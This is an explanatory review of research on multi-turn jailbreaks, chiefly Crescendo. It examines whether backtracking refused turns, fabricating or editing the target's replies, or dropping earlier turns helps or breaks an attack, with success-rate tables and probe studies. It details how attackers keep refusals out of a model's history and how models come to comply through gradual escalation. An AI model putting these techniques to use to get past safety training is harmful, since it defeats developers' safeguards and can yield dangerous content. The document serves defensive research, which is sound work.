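# Does removing parts of a conversation stop a multi-turn jailbreak or help it?

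## What a multi-turn jailbreak is and what it means to remove part of it

A jailbreak is an input that leads a large language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the harmful request over several messages in a conversation. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such attacks, treats this as their common structure, in which no single message reveals the whole aim. The target model is the model whose safety training the attacker tries to defeat. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of turns in one attempt.

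An attacker can delete a message that the target refused and try another in its place. A researcher can delete the opening of a finished attack to test whether the rest still works. Companies that run chat models also shorten long conversations to fit the length a model can handle. The effect of any of these deletions on an attack depends on how the model uses earlier messages.

### How a chat model uses the conversation

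A chat model keeps no memory from one reply to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, so a chat program has to send the earlier messages, called the conversation history, again with each new one. OpenAI's example is a knock-knock joke, where the latest line makes sense only alongside the lines before it. The history has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process in a single request, so a very long conversation must eventually lose some of its content.

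Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call the Claude models from their own programs, also says that developers can write the model's earlier replies in a history themselves. The model therefore works from whatever version of the history the developer sends.

A model also needs the history to identify what a user is referring to. Suppose a user asks for three soup recipes and then writes "now the second one, for six people". The second message doesn't name the recipe, so the model can't identify it if someone deletes the earlier reply that listed all three.

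### Crescendo

Most of the experiments on removal build on an attack that uses this kind of back-reference. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) at Microsoft introduced it as Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with a general question about a subject close to the forbidden one. In each later message, the attacker asks for a little more and refers back to what the target model has just written, so they seldom have to state the goal. Most of the objectionable material comes from the target's replies, so a filter that reads only the user's messages finds little to block.

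Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a model that refuses the direct request may comply with this attack because language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. They compare the attack to the "foot-in-the-door" technique from psychology, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one, but this analogy does not establish a mechanism. In a small test on Meta's LLaMA-2 70b, they added more and more angry sentences to the context and found that the model became more likely to continue a fixed opening with a swear word. In *Crescendo*, a later account for general readers, Russinovich and Salem (2025) conclude that the whole conversation history shapes a model's output, and they note that the attack is not effective on systems that keep no history. A test of one model and one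 swear word is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though the dependence on history itself follows from how chat models work.

Length alone does not seem to explain the effect. In controlled comparisons of attacks that stay within one conversation, Li and colleagues found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the steps than on matched increases in text or the number of queries. If that holds generally, it matters which turns someone removes as well as how many.

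Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack with a tool they named Crescendomation. A second language model, the attack model, writes the user's messages and adapts them to the target's replies. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 was the attack model, each conversation ran for at most ten rounds, and each task had ten independent runs. The targets included GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA-2 70b. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the success rates from that period are out of date.

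### A simple model of the attack

Li and colleagues give a general formulation in which an attacker may run several conversations at once. For a single conversation it comes down to three lines:

$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1})$$

$$H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

$$\text{success if } J(r_t, T) \ge \tau \text{ for some } t \le N$$

In the first line, the target model $V$ produces its reply $r_t$ at turn $t$ from the new user message $q_t$ and the conversation history $H_{t-1}$. The second line adds the message and reply to the history. The starting history $H_0$ contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, if any. In the third line, a judge $J$ scores the reply against the harmful objective $T$. The attack succeeds at the first turn where the score reaches the threshold $\tau$, and fails if no score reaches it within $N$ turns.

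The tilde in the first line stands for a random draw. The target can refuse a message once and answer it the next time with the same history, so simply resending the message has some chance of working. A fair test of deletion has to account for this and specify whether a deleted turn still counts against the budget. In the published algorithm for Crescendo, a refused message uses up a round even though it is removed from the target's history.

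The judge is a model or classifier that scores how far a reply fulfils the harmful request. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4, which returned a yes or no, a percentage and a written reason. A second GPT-4 pass checked the reason, because the first judge sometimes wrote that a reply had done the task but did not mark it as a success, on safety grounds. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, had their judge score replies from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Judges of every kind sometimes mark failed attacks as successes and successful ones as failures.

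The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. It depends heavily on how many tries each request gets. Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo against GPT-4 on 50 harmful tasks. From the same conversations, they reported an ASR of 56.2% when they averaged over all runs and 98% when they counted a task as broken if any run succeeded.

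### The target's history and the attacker's record

The three lines above contain a single history. Once someone deletes a message, we need to distinguish the history that the target receives from the record that the attacker keeps.

Crescendomation keeps separate histories for the attacker and the target. When the target refuses a question or a content filter steps in, the tool erases the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, marked as refused or filtered. The attacker's history also holds the judge's evaluations and short summaries of the target's replies. The next message is therefore based on a record that includes the refusal, while the target's history has no trace of it. In the notation above, the reply depends on the target's history, $H^V$, and the next user message depends on the attacker's, $H^A$. Deletion shrinks only $H^V$. The same is true when the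 attacker is a person, who still remembers what the model refused after editing the message away.

This limits what an experiment on removal can prove. Suppose a researcher deletes the first two turns of a finished attack and the rest still works. The target evidently did not need those turns in its context, but the attacker may have needed them, because the replies showed what to ask next. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), who ran tests of this kind, note the same limitation in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*.

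The conversation a user sees can also differ from the one the model reads, even when no attack is involved. According to AWS's *Chat history compaction in Amazon Q Developer*, the company's programming assistant can replace a long conversation with a summary and then answer from the summary, while the full conversation stays on the user's screen until the session ends.

### What people remove

The experiments remove four different things from the target's history:

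- Refused exchanges. Deleting a refused exchange and asking again from the same point is backtracking. Crescendo does this with a reworded question. Tang and colleagues also reword, but if the target keeps refusing they discard the exchange and go on to the next message in their plan.
- The earliest turns. Wei and colleagues drop the opening user messages and send the remaining ones, word for word, in a new conversation where the target writes fresh replies. This is a replay. It takes away more than the opening, since the target's original replies to the later messages disappear as well.
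- The model's own replies, in whole or in part. Tang and colleagues keep the replies that answer a question but strip out safety warnings and smooth over the gaps, so that the history contains text the target never wrote.
- The whole history. The attacker starts a new conversation. Some of the content may survive the move: Wei and colleagues contrast their own method with M2S, which rewrites an entire dialogue as one prompt.

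A result for one of these does not carry over to another. A refusal gives later messages little to refer to, whereas the later messages in a Crescendo attack are mostly about the content of the earlier replies.

### Who can remove it

Ordinary users can usually remove the latest messages from a conversation. In manual tests, Russinovich and colleagues edited refused questions and resent them in ChatGPT and Gemini, and started a new session when a chat service didn't allow editing. Anthropic lets users edit and retry earlier messages even in a chat that Claude has ended. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* describes another option, which copies a conversation up to a chosen reply into a parallel thread, leaving out everything after it.

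Taking one message out of the middle is harder. When Bharat_Chourasiya asked for this on OpenAI's forum, in *Delete individual messages*, the answer was that ChatGPT users can delete a whole chat but have no standard option to remove a single message. Editing may be getting more restricted too. In a 2026 thread on the same forum, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a user complained that ChatGPT locked each message as soon as the next one was sent, though another reported that an older version of the mobile app still allowed edits. These are users' reports about one product at one time.

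Developers have far more control. If their program sends the history with every call, they can delete a message from anywhere in the conversation by leaving it out. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to store the conversation on their own servers (Anthropic's version is in beta), but developers can still choose to send the history themselves.

Anthropic has begun to restrict such edits on its recent models. These models reason before they answer, and the developer's program receives the reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next message. Under Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company checks the messages that came before that reasoning and rejects the request if a developer has edited or deleted any of them. The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic's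 stated purpose is to hinder distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's output to train another model, and it does not mention multi-turn jailbreaks as a reason. Developers can still delete messages if they have the affected reasoning dropped, and the request then goes through with the shortened history. Anthropic also allows them to start a new conversation from a summary, without the old turns or reasoning.

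Some software routinely deletes refused exchanges, so a provider that sees a refused turn disappear cannot infer an attack from that alone. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers that can stop a Claude reply midway when they detect a possible policy violation. It tells developers in *Handle streaming refusals* that after such a stop they must remove or rephrase the turn that caused it, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. This instruction applies to classifier stops; when the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text and stays in the history unless someone removes it.

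Providers can remove material themselves. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude replaces older turns with a summary, and Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how old tool results and reasoning are cleared. These removals do not trigger the check on edited histories. Anthropic offers compaction because long conversations run out of space and the quality of replies falls as a conversation grows. A provider could use the same methods to remove turns for safety reasons, so the effect of removal matters to defenders.

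That effect is hard to predict from how a chat model works. A refusal in the history may make the target more likely to refuse again, in which case deleting it helps the attacker. But the history also contains the replies that later messages refer to and the gradual build-up that Crescendo relies on, and the attack may fail without them. The target's response may also depend mostly on the last few messages, in which case removing earlier ones would make little difference.

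## The view that removing refusals keeps an attack alive

On this view, a refusal hinders an attacker in two ways. The target model withholds the answer, and the refusal stays in the conversation history, where it makes the model more likely to refuse again. Deleting the refused exchange removes the second effect, though the attacker still doesn't have the answer.

This view builds on an explanation that Russinovich and colleagues proposed for Crescendo: language models tend to continue the patterns in their context. If a run of helpful replies makes another helpful reply more likely, a refusal in the history should make another refusal more likely.

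### The argument

Tang and colleagues made this argument in 2025 to justify part of their attack. They start from earlier findings that chat models retain information from the dialogue and tend to open a reply with a stock phrase, such as "sure" when they comply and "sorry" when they refuse. They infer that a model will reject later questions more often if its history contains refusal phrases. They extend the claim to safety warnings, which a model may add even when it answers the question.

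Let $H$ be a history that still contains a refused exchange, and let $H'$ be the same history without it. For the same next message $q$, the claim is:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid q, H) > P(\text{refusal} \mid q, H')$$

The two findings don't establish this claim. The one about stock phrases concerns how a single reply begins, not how one reply affects a later one. Tang and colleagues also give examples of real conversations in which a model gave warnings and then refused the next questions. But a model that treats a subject as dangerous would probably do both anyway, so the examples can't show that the warnings caused the refusals.

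A small test in the Crescendo paper supports this view more directly. Russinovich and colleagues took a three-message attack on Meta's LLaMA-2 70b and gave the model its own earlier reply one sentence at a time. At each step they measured how likely its next answer was to begin with "Sure", which usually meant that it would comply, or with "I", which usually meant that it would refuse. Compliance became more likely as they added sentences, except where a sentence mentioned that the subject was controversial. Such a mild warning set the attack back, but the probability of compliance still reached 100% by the end of the reply. This was one short example on a model that is now several generations old.

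Anthropic advises removing or rephrasing a turn after one of its classifiers has stopped the reply. This advice also seems to fit the argument, but the classifier may just be reacting to the same content again, which can happen without the model continuing a pattern.

### Discarding a question that the target keeps refusing

Tang and colleagues apply this argument in their method, which discards questions the target keeps refusing. For each harmful request, an attack model prepares three plans of five questions each. When the target refuses a question, the attack model can reword it up to twice and revise the rest of the plan once. If the target still refuses, the attack model discards the exchange and moves on.

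Tang and colleagues use the term "active fabrication" for both this discarding and editing safety warnings out of the target's answers. They use "global refinement" for continually rewriting the remaining questions.

To test how much each component contributed, they then ran four versions of the attack on six models from 2024, using 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. A GPT-4o judge scored the replies. The table gives the ASR for each version.

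| Target model | Initial plan only | With discarding and editing | With rewriting of the plan | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 48% | 74% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 82% | 92% | 96% |

Averaged over the six models, discarding and editing raised the attack success rate from 58% to 64% when the attack kept its initial plan, and from about 76% to 81% when it rewrote the plan as it went. Rewriting the plan raised the rate about three times as much, by 17 to 18 points, both with and without discarding and editing.

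Eleven of the twelve comparisons show a gain, but most of the gains are small for a sample of 50 requests. A gain of four percentage points, for example, is two more requests out of 50. A rate near 80% has a standard error of about six points at this sample size. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because every version uses the same requests, but the result for any single model could still be chance.

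The larger problem is that Tang and colleagues switched discarding and editing on and off together. The attack discards a question only after several rewordings have failed. If rewording usually works, the attack seldom discards anything, and most of the gain would come from the edited answers. The experiment therefore supports the broader idea that a history without refusals and warnings helps the attacker, but it doesn't measure how much removing refusals contributes.

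### Backtracking in Crescendo

Crescendo removes refusals earlier in the process. Its tool, Crescendomation, uses a model called the Refusal Judge to check each reply, and backtracks at the first refusal or filter block. It deletes the refused question from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's record, so the attack model can take the failure into account when it writes another.

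Russinovich and colleagues limited the tool to ten such retractions so it could not reword questions indefinitely. Under their published algorithm, any refusal after the tenth stays in the target's history and the attack continues. In their manual tests, they allowed up to four attempts per task and backtracked in most of them.

They also tested what backtracking contributes by running Crescendomation against GPT-4 in 2024 on 15 tasks, with a limit of zero, five or ten retractions. At a limit of zero, every refusal stays in the history. The effect depended on the task. Without backtracking, a request for political misinformation still succeeded in every run, but a request for an extremist manifesto became difficult. This would be expected if backtracking works by removing refusals, since it can't help with a task that the target rarely refuses.

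Russinovich and colleagues then raised the number of rounds from ten to twenty to see whether a longer conversation could make up for less backtracking. It only partly did. This is the best evidence in either paper that removing refusals itself matters, because the attacker with less backtracking had at least as many tries and still did worse. That attacker could send at least twenty messages in twenty rounds, while an attacker with ten rounds and ten retractions could send at most twenty, even if retractions don't count towards the rounds.

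The result doesn't show why the refusals hurt the attack. They may have made further refusals more likely, as Tang and colleagues argue. But Crescendo's messages also refer back to the target's latest reply, and a refusal gives the next message little to build on. Backtracking would help under either explanation, though only the first depends on the model continuing a pattern of refusal. The test also covered only one model.

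### Backtracking against reminders

Russinovich and colleagues also tested Crescendomation on GPT-4 with two defences that add text to the conversation. Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization wrap each user message in a template that reminds the model to stay ethical and act on its values. The defences lowered the attack success rate on some tasks, mainly the harder ones, and made little difference on others.

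The researchers then raised the limits on rounds and backtracking from ten to twenty, and the attack did better. On one task about illegal drugs, for example, it now got past Self-Reminder. They also tried thirty rounds, but the conversations no longer fit in GPT-4's context window, partly because Goal Prioritization makes the model write out its reasoning each time.

This result is some evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which any safety text in the history makes refusals more likely. If that were true, longer conversations should have become safer as the reminders accumulated. But the reminders were part of the user's messages, and a model may respond differently to its own earlier refusals.

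Extra tries could also explain much of the improvement. Russinovich and colleagues counted a defence as broken if the attack succeeded in at least one run, and this measure rises with the number of tries even if nothing else changes. If each message had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten messages would succeed about 40% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 64% of the time. Messages in a real conversation are not independent, but more tries still raise the chance of at least one success.

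It is also unclear whether the tests counted a retraction as a round. One setting allowed ten rounds and twenty retractions. In the published algorithm, a refused message uses up a round, so ten rounds can never contain more than ten retractions, and this setting would be no different from one that allowed ten of each. Russinovich and colleagues listed it separately, which suggests that their tests counted retractions on top of the rounds. If so, raising the retraction limit also gave the attacker more messages.

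### A standard setting with different limits

Later studies adopted backtracking when they adopted the software. Crescendomation is part of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems, and researchers who use it to run Crescendo set separate limits on turns and backtracking.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) let each attack backtrack, or remove a refusal and try again, up to ten times. They ran 20 attacks for each of ten harmful objectives against both Llama 3 8B and a version with circuit breakers, a form of extra training that interrupts harmful output. An automated judge counted 54.2% of the attacks on the protected version as successful. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the training had not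 covered. The defence was much less effective against multi-turn attacks, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not vary the backtracking limit, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to backtracking.

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) used the same toolkit with a limit of eight turns and two backtracks. They generated 7,525 attacks on four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that they could look for early signs of an attack in the conversations. Their judge rated 69.6% of the attacks as successful, and these took 3.3 turns on average.

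Tang and colleagues also ran Crescendo, to compare it with their own method, using five rounds and ten backtracks. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn attacks, allowing each at most three retries per turn and ten exchanges with the target in total.

| Study | Turn limit | Backtracking limit | Target | Crescendo's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | 10 | 10 | GPT-4 | 56.2% |
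| Tang and colleagues | 5 | 10 | Six models from 2024 | 8.9% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 10 | 10 | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 54.2% |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | 8 | 2 | Four open-weight models | 69.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 exchanges in total | 3 retries per turn | GPT-4o | 79.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 exchanges in total | 3 retries per turn | GPT-5 | 24.8% |

These rates are not directly comparable. The study with the lowest backtracking limit reports a higher rate than all three studies that allowed ten, but it also used different targets, harmful requests and judges. Rates can differ widely even for the same target. For Crescendo on GPT-4o, Tang and colleagues found an ASR of 9% and Zhang and colleagues found 79.3%, although both used requests from HarmBench and a five-point judge. Tang and colleagues used half as many rounds, an older attack model (GPT-3.5 Turbo)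 and a third-party version of the attack. A high backtracking limit evidently doesn't make up for weaknesses in the rest of the setup.

### Removal, another try and a missing step

Backtracking changes at least three things at once. It removes the refusal from the target's history. It gives the attacker another try, which has some chance of working whatever the history contains. The new question is also usually different, and the attack model that writes it has a record of what failed.

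Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on the value of extra tries. They ran each attack once with the generous limits of its original design, up to 50 exchanges, and once with the equal limits described above. Crescendo's ASR changed by at most five points across four target models, and was slightly higher under the tighter limits on three of them. The ASR of Chain of Attack, which can step back repeatedly when a conversation is not moving towards its goal, fell by 12 to 35 points under the tighter limits. The ASR reported for such an attack partly reflects how long the attacker could keep searching. But Chain of Attack also steps back when replies drift from the goal without a refusal, so these drops don't measure the value of removing refusals.

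Crescendo's steady results suggest that a few retries per turn are enough. Zhang and colleagues allowed retries in both settings, so their comparison doesn't measure how much less successful Crescendo would be without them. When they swapped single components between attacks, the method of writing the messages mattered most, and the rules for retrying and changing course had moderate effects. They conclude that researchers should hold the limits and the judge constant when comparing success rates.

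To isolate the effect of removing a refusal, an experimenter would have to send the same message after the same conversation, with and without the refusal in its history, and give both versions the same number of tries. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Russinovich and colleagues did this. The comparison between extra rounds and backtracking comes closest, but the attack model wrote new messages in every run.

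Backtracking keeps trying to get past the same point, whereas the method of Tang and colleagues eventually discards the question and moves on, even though later questions may depend on that answer. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with this problem. Discarding and editing lowered the ASR by two points when the remaining questions stayed as planned, but raised it by 14 points when the attack model could rewrite them to suit the new history. The two-point drop is a difference of one request out of 50, so this is only a hint that an attack needs to adjust its later questions after dropping one.

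## The view that removing earlier turns breaks an attack

On this view, deleting a turn that the target model answered can make an attack fail, even if every remaining message stays the same. The reply may contain facts or wording that the next message relies on, and it shows the target already helping with the subject. An attacker loses almost nothing by deleting a refused exchange, because it gives later messages little to build on.

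Some experiments test this view by deleting earlier turns and measuring whether the target model still complies. Others keep the harmful reply fixed and examine how the model represents it internally when less of the conversation comes before it.

### Skipping turns in a three-step attack

In the original test, from 2024, Russinovich and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA-2 70b and the same three-message attack as in their sentence-by-sentence test. The attack had a mild goal, which was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first message asked about swearing in general, the second narrowed the subject to that word, and the third, without naming the word, asked the model to use it. The researchers left out the first turn, or reworded the last message, and measured how likely the model was to comply.

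| Messages sent | Probability of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| First, second and a reworded third that names the word | Below 1% |

Without the first turn, the probability fell by about 64 percentage points for the second message and 83 for the third. A missing reference can't explain the 83-point drop, because the remaining turn still named the word that the third message referred to. A refusal in the history can't explain it either, because Russinovich and colleagues measured the third message after the model had complied with the second. The first turn must have contributed something else. It may have presented the subject as a matter of language history, or added more related text and one more example of a helpful reply, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

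The last row of the table shows that an intact history was not enough either. The model almost never complied when the final message named the word. The refusals came from combining the word and the request to use it in one message, because the model accepted the second message, which also named the word, after the first turn.

This suggests why an attacker may find it hard to make up for a deleted turn. The obvious fix is to spell out what the later message refers to, but that means stating the forbidden request plainly.

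As in the sentence-by-sentence test, these percentages are the probability that a reply begins with "Sure", and a model can start that way and then write something harmless. The figures also describe single points in one short conversation, so 99.9% means that the model was nearly certain to begin its reply with "Sure", not that 999 attacks in 1,000 succeeded. A swear word is close to the border of what models refuse, so the effect of skipping a turn could be quite different for a dangerous request.

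### Deleting one sentence instead of a whole turn

A smaller deletion had almost no effect. In the sentence-by-sentence test, the fourth sentence of the model's earlier reply raised the probability of compliance the most. When Russinovich and colleagues left that sentence out and added the others one at a time as before, the probability still reached 100%. They saw similar results when they removed other influential sentences. In their 2025 account of the attack, Russinovich and Salem conclude that the conversation has a cumulative effect and that no single sentence causes the jailbreak.

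This is compatible with the result for whole turns. If one sentence is missing from a reply, the others can make up for it because they cover the same subject, but deleting a turn removes the user message and the model's whole reply.

The measure may also hide part of the effect, because a probability close to 100% changes little even when the odds change a lot. Suppose the full reply puts the odds of compliance at 20,000 to 1, and one sentence accounts for a factor of 20. Removing that sentence cuts the odds to 1,000 to 1 but lowers the probability only from 99.995% to 99.9%. A sentence could therefore matter a lot and still seem unnecessary, particularly in an attack that works as reliably as this one.

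### A larger deletion test

A 2026 experiment applied the same idea to many attacks. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, wanted to know which turns deserve credit for a successful attack. They took finished trajectories, deleted one turn before the last, and had the target answer the unchanged final message again. In the notation used earlier, for a trajectory of $T$ turns with turn $t$ removed:

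$$r'_T \sim V(\cdot \mid q_T,\; H_{T-1} \setminus \{(q_t, r_t)\})$$

A judge then scored the new reply $r'_T$ for harmfulness, and the researchers compared the result with the original outcome. In successful attacks, deleting a turn made the outcome safe in 47.1% of cases and left it harmful in 52.9%. In failed attacks, deleting a turn left the outcome safe in 94.1% of cases and made it harmful in 5.9%.

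Deletion therefore made successful attacks fail much more often than it made failed ones succeed. But the test as He and colleagues define it compares one original reply with one new reply, and the target's replies vary at random, so part of that difference could be due to chance. If the full history produced a harmful reply only 80% of the time, a fifth of all turns would look essential even if none of them mattered. Sampling a second reply with the full history intact would show how much of the 47.1% is due to chance.

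For the other turns, He et al. removed only one at a time, which doesn't show that an attacker could drop half of the conversation at once. Two turns can each seem unnecessary because the other covers the same ground. Wei et al. tested this directly by removing several opening messages together, and found that about half of the user messages were enough on average.

The later replies also stayed in the history. The target had written them after seeing the deleted turn, so they may have kept some of its content. This would make the test underestimate how much a turn contributed to the attack, while the random draws push the estimate up.

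He and colleagues also used a separate classifier to label each user message as safe, controversial or unsafe. Successful attacks usually opened with safe messages and became more harmful later. Failed ones tended either to become harmful too early or to stay harmless to the end. This fits the idea that early turns prepare the target for later ones, but it is a correlation. An attack model that times its requests well may also write better messages in general.

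### Does the last message do most of the work?

If the wording of the last message explains most of an attack's success, the earlier turns should matter less. Two other papers give conflicting evidence on this.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models that refused harmful requests at first became much more likely to comply as a persistent adversarial user continued the conversation. The experiments explored every branch of a tree of conversations down to the eleventh turn and followed a sample of branches to a depth of 101. The share of safe replies kept falling in the longer conversations, and increases in the explicit harmfulness of the latest user messages could not explain the decline. The paper attributes it to a process that depends on the conversation history. Extra tries probably don't explain the decline, because the paper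 measures the share of safe replies at a given depth, not the chance of at least one success by that point. But the experiment did not remove any earlier turns, and later messages might be more persuasive in ways that a measure of explicit harmfulness misses.

*Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion for AGILE, a method that places an invented dialogue before a reworded harmful request. When the researchers left out the rewording, success dropped sharply in most cases. They concluded that the attack's strength comes mainly from the wording of the final message rather than the conversation history.

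The difference may lie in how much the final message depends on the earlier turns. AGILE rewords the request itself, and a message that still makes sense alone can work without the earlier turns. In Crescendo, the last message is often a short reference to the target's own reply. In the LLaMA-2 result, the final message worked because it left the sensitive part to the earlier turns, but this also made it depend on them.

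### Reading the same reply with less of the conversation

Counting refusals shows whether a deletion matters but not what it changes inside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied those internal changes in 2025 with five successful Crescendo conversations, which they wrote by hand against the version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers. The conversations also work against the original model, so the researchers could compare the two models.

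A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers called a representation, which has 4,096 numbers in this model. Each layer revises the token's representation based on the text before it, so the same sentence has different representations depending on the conversation before it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the final harmful reply exactly as it was and varied how many of the most recent turns the model received. For a conversation of $n$ turns, the input with the last $k$ turns is:

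$$x_k = (q_{n-k+1},\, r_{n-k+1},\, \ldots,\, q_n,\, r_n)$$

The model reads only the last user message and the harmful reply $r_n$ at $k=1$, and the whole conversation at $k=n$. Representations were then examined for the tokens in $r_n$, which are the same for every $k$.

To interpret these representations, they trained probes, small neural networks that classify a single token's representation as harmful or benign. The training data was 2,400 harmful and 2,400 ordinary exchanges from the data used for the circuit breakers, each a single prompt and reply. On held-out tokens, the probes were right 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the protected one.

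As the model received more turns, the probe classed fewer tokens of the harmful reply as harmful. The sharpest fall usually came between $k=1$ and $k=2$. One of the five conversations, about firearms, did not show this fall, perhaps because the training data contained few similar examples. When the model received the whole conversation, the replies looked more like the benign examples than the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a plain statement of the harmful request, the probe consistently classed a larger share of tokens as harmful.

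Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo may work because each message lacks explicitly harmful content, so the model's representations remain in a region associated with benign text and the model complies. Under this explanation, the context contains everything the model needs for a harmful reply by the last turn, but the model still represents that reply as benign.

The result means that a harmful reply looks harmful again when the earlier turns are removed. But where the cut falls matters more than its size. Most of the change usually occurs between one turn and two, so removing the opening of a long conversation while keeping the last few turns should make much less difference than removing everything except the last turn.

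#### The user's messages or the model's replies

Russinovich and colleagues emphasised the influence of the model's own text. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by masking the model's earlier replies, so that the final reply could draw on the user's messages but not on those replies. In some conversations, the share of tokens classed as harmful went up, which suggests that the earlier replies had made the final one look more benign. In others, masking made little difference, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages had more influence.

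In another test, Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole conversation up to the final reply into one user message, so the model had no indication that it had written any of the earlier replies. The probe gave nearly the same results as for the normal conversation. When the protected model generated new answers to these pasted versions, it produced the harmful content in four of the five cases and refused the one about firearms. The content of the earlier text seems to have mattered more than who had apparently written it. The researchers add that this is not a practical attack, because someone has to supply the replies in advance.

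#### What the probe can show

Five conversations is a small sample, and all come from one kind of attack on two versions of one model from 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to some difference other than harmfulness between its training examples and the Crescendo conversations.

The probe learned from single exchanges, and only the input at $k=1$ is a single exchange, so the sharp fall at $k=2$ could partly reflect this mismatch. The results hardly changed in the pasted version, which has no markers between turns, so the markers are not responsible. But that version still included a long stretch of earlier text. Placing the same harmful reply after an equally long, unrelated and harmless conversation would help separate the effect of the attack from the effect of having any history.

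The experiment also doesn't measure whether the attack would succeed without the earlier turns. At $k=1$, the model reads a harmful reply that it wrote when it could see the full conversation. It might not write that reply from the last message alone. If that message only asks for more detail on a numbered step, the model would have no steps to expand on, and the attack would fail even if the request looked benign.

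### One message or a simulated dialogue

Pasting a conversation into one message keeps its words but removes the turn structure. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) compares this flattened format with two others. The attack model writes an entire dialogue, including invented replies from the target, and sends it in a single request. The target answers only the final message.

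They used 50 requests from HarmBench and delivered each attack in three ways: the final harmful request alone, the whole dialogue flattened into one user message, or the dialogue with its alternating turns. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 5. A 4 means a nearly complete set of instructions that a competent person could use with modest extra work, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. Each cell in the table gives the share of requests whose replies scored at least 4, then the share whose replies scored 5.

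| Target model | Request alone | One flattened message | Simulated dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 48% / 12% | 72% / 38% | 90% / 74% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 20% / 4% | 62% / 20% | 100% / 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44% / 6% | 94% / 22% | 100% / 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% / 14% | 66% / 36% | 100% / 92% |
| Average | 37.5% / 9% | 73.5% / 29% | 97.5% / 90% |

Removing the context altogether made the attack much less successful. At the lower threshold, a score of at least 4, most of the loss came from losing the content rather than the structure. The structure mattered more at the higher threshold, a score of 5, most clearly for Qwen3 8B. Flattening the conversation removes its structure but keeps its content. This lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's replies that scored at least 4 by only six points, but the share that scored 5 fell from 98% to 22%, so the model still helped in most cases but less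 completely.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues say the dialogue has an advantage because developers train chat models to stay consistent across turns. If the history shows the model agreeing to help, a refusal would contradict its apparent earlier replies. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately.

The comparison also favours the dialogue format. The attack model had up to 100 attempts at each request, all as dialogues, and its search used the scores to guide later attempts. The flattened messages therefore contain text developed for dialogue. An equally long search for effective flattened messages might have narrowed the gap.

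The figures for the request alone also need caution. In the same paper's main experiment, gpt-oss 120B gave no reply that scored 4 or more to a direct request, but here the rate is 48%. This may be because the researchers sent the final message of the evolved dialogue, which is a reworded version of the original request. They describe what they sent only as the final harmful request. If they sent the reworded version, the first column of the table shows the attack's success rate with all earlier turns removed.

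### Why flattening mattered in one study and not in the other

Flattening lowered attack success in the study by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues but barely changed the representations that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured. The main reason is probably that the two studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues probed a harmful reply that was already in the input, while Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues asked the target model for a new reply. How a model represents given words may depend mainly on the surrounding content, while whether it helps could also depend on whether the history shows it helping before.

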